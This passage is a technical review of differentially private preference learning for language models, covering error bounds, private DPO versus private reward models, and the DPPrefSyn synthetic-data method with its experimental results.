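$$\max\left\{\frac dn,\;\min\left(\frac1{n\varepsilon},\frac d{n^2\varepsilon^2}\right)\right\}.$$

The d/n term comes from earlier work without privacy. The proof derives the other terms from two problems that differ only on a rare kind of prompt, where the reward difference has size c but opposite signs. Suppose these prompts make up 1/d of the data. Switching problems then changes about nc/d labels on average. A private algorithm cannot reliably respond to fewer than about 1/ε changed records, so it cannot distinguish the problems when c is below about d/(nε). When c is small, a mistake adds loss proportional to c² on 1/d of the prompts, which gives d/(n²ε²). When c is large, the loss grows only linearly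 with c, which gives 1/(nε).

The table compares the two bounds, leaving out β, constants and logarithms.

| Sample size | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1/ε² | d/n | d/n |
| Between d/ε and 1/ε² | d/(n²ε²) | d/(n²ε²) |
| Below both | d/(n²ε²) | Larger of d/n and 1/(nε) |

The middle row applies only when ε is below 1/d. With 1,000 features, ε must be below 0.001, which is far stricter than any privacy level in the experiments. At ordinary privacy levels, the bounds match only where the statistical error dominates.

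#### Tests against private DPO

In the synthetic tests at ε = 1, Cho and Sun also compared their method with DPO trained by DP-SGD. The table gives the average regularised gap.

| β | Comparisons | Private reward model | Private DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.270 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.323 | 0.176 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.070 | 0.093 |

At β = 2, private DPO's gap was 4.8 times the reference policy's, so training made the policy worse. Cho and Sun attribute such failures to noise in the policy update. But if the policy is log-linear in the same features, DPO and reward modelling fit the same logistic regression, with βθ in place of the reward coefficients. The methods coincide at β = 1, where the table shows equal gaps. At β = 2, the same noise in θ changes the implicit reward twice as much as at β = 1. The difference between the methods may therefore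 come from how the noise and step size scale with β, which a trainer can adjust.

For the language-model test, they trained a linear reward on 32,000 HH comparisons, using features from the two-billion-parameter Gemma model, and tested it on 8,000 more. It ranked the preferred response higher in 58.9% of pairs at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Private DPO scored about 52% on a different measure, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response a higher total log-probability. That total generally falls as a response gets longer and, unlike DPO's implicit reward, does not subtract the reference policy's log-probability. The comparison therefore does not show that private DPO learned less. The results also don't include a reward model trained without privacy, so they don't show how much the noise reduced accuracy.

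### Private synthetic comparisons

Gao and Yang's method, DPPrefSyn, also learns private linear rewards, but uses them to label new data. The developer can then train any number of models on the synthetic comparisons, with DPO or another method, without further privacy loss.

The procedure first uses a public embedding model to convert each private prompt and response into a vector of about 1,000 numbers. For each comparison, it subtracts the rejected response's vector from the preferred one's. Differentially private principal component analysis then finds 20 directions that capture much of the variation in these differences, which leaves fewer coefficients to learn from noisy data.

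A private clustering algorithm then sorts the comparisons into five groups. People with similar tastes should produce differences that point in similar directions, so the groups serve as proxies for types of annotator. DP-SGD trains one linear reward per group. Of a total privacy budget of ε = 4, the components and the clustering use 0.5 each, and reward training uses 3. Because the groups are disjoint, Gao and Yang count the budget for reward training once rather than once per group.

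In the last stage, a chat model writes five responses to each public prompt, and the algorithm picks a group with probability proportional to its size. The response with the highest reward for that group becomes the preferred response and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected response, unless their rewards differ by less than 0.5.

The privacy theorem states that the synthetic dataset is (ε, δ)-private, but the proof seems to omit a step. It lists the components, the clustering and the reward training as the only uses of private data, although the published algorithm also counts the records in each group exactly. Adding noise to the five counts would fix this with little loss of accuracy, because each retained group contains at least a ninth of the dataset.

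Gao and Yang give no bound on the policy trained from the synthetic data. Such a bound would have to account for the error in the private rewards, the difference between public and private prompts, the quality of the generated responses and DPO's own error. The synthetic labels also do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, because within each group the response with the higher reward always wins, and the dataset pools groups with different rewards.

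In the main experiment, the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters did better after training on synthetic data than on real data, even without privacy. The table gives win rates after supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

| Dataset | DP-SGD on real data, ε = 2 (%) | Real data without privacy (%) | DPPrefSyn, ε = 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 6.2 | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| HH dialogues | 37.0 | 38.7 | 56.5 |
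| Reddit summaries | 62.0 | 64.5 | 68.5 |

Much of this gain comes from imitating the chat model that wrote the responses. On HH, supervised fine-tuning on the synthetic preferred responses alone reached 55.2%, and DPO added only 1.3 points. The results also depend heavily on which model writes the responses. On OpenAssistant at ε = 4, the Qwen3 model reached 86.5% with responses from its own instruction-tuned version, but 51.7% with responses from Llama 3, below the 54.9% from DP-SGD on real data. Llama 3 also did worse than DP-SGD with responses from the instruction-tuned Llama.

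Gao and Yang partly control for response quality by having the DP-SGD baseline use responses from the same generator as DPPrefSyn. On OpenAssistant at ε = 4, this raised the baseline's win rate from 6.1% to 9.5%, compared with 11.9% for DPPrefSyn. Choosing the preferred response at random from the same candidates would show more directly how much the private preferences contribute.

Gao and Yang also tested whether an attacker could tell training records from unseen ones. For Qwen3 trained with DP-SGD at ε = 4, the attacker ranked a random training record above a random unseen one 70% of the time, compared with 74% without privacy. The 70% figure is consistent with the guarantee, since ε = 4 permits up to about 98%. With DPPrefSyn, the figure was 51%, close to guessing, whether the privacy noise was on or off. This low figure therefore reflects training on new text and is little evidence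 of the formal guarantee's strength.
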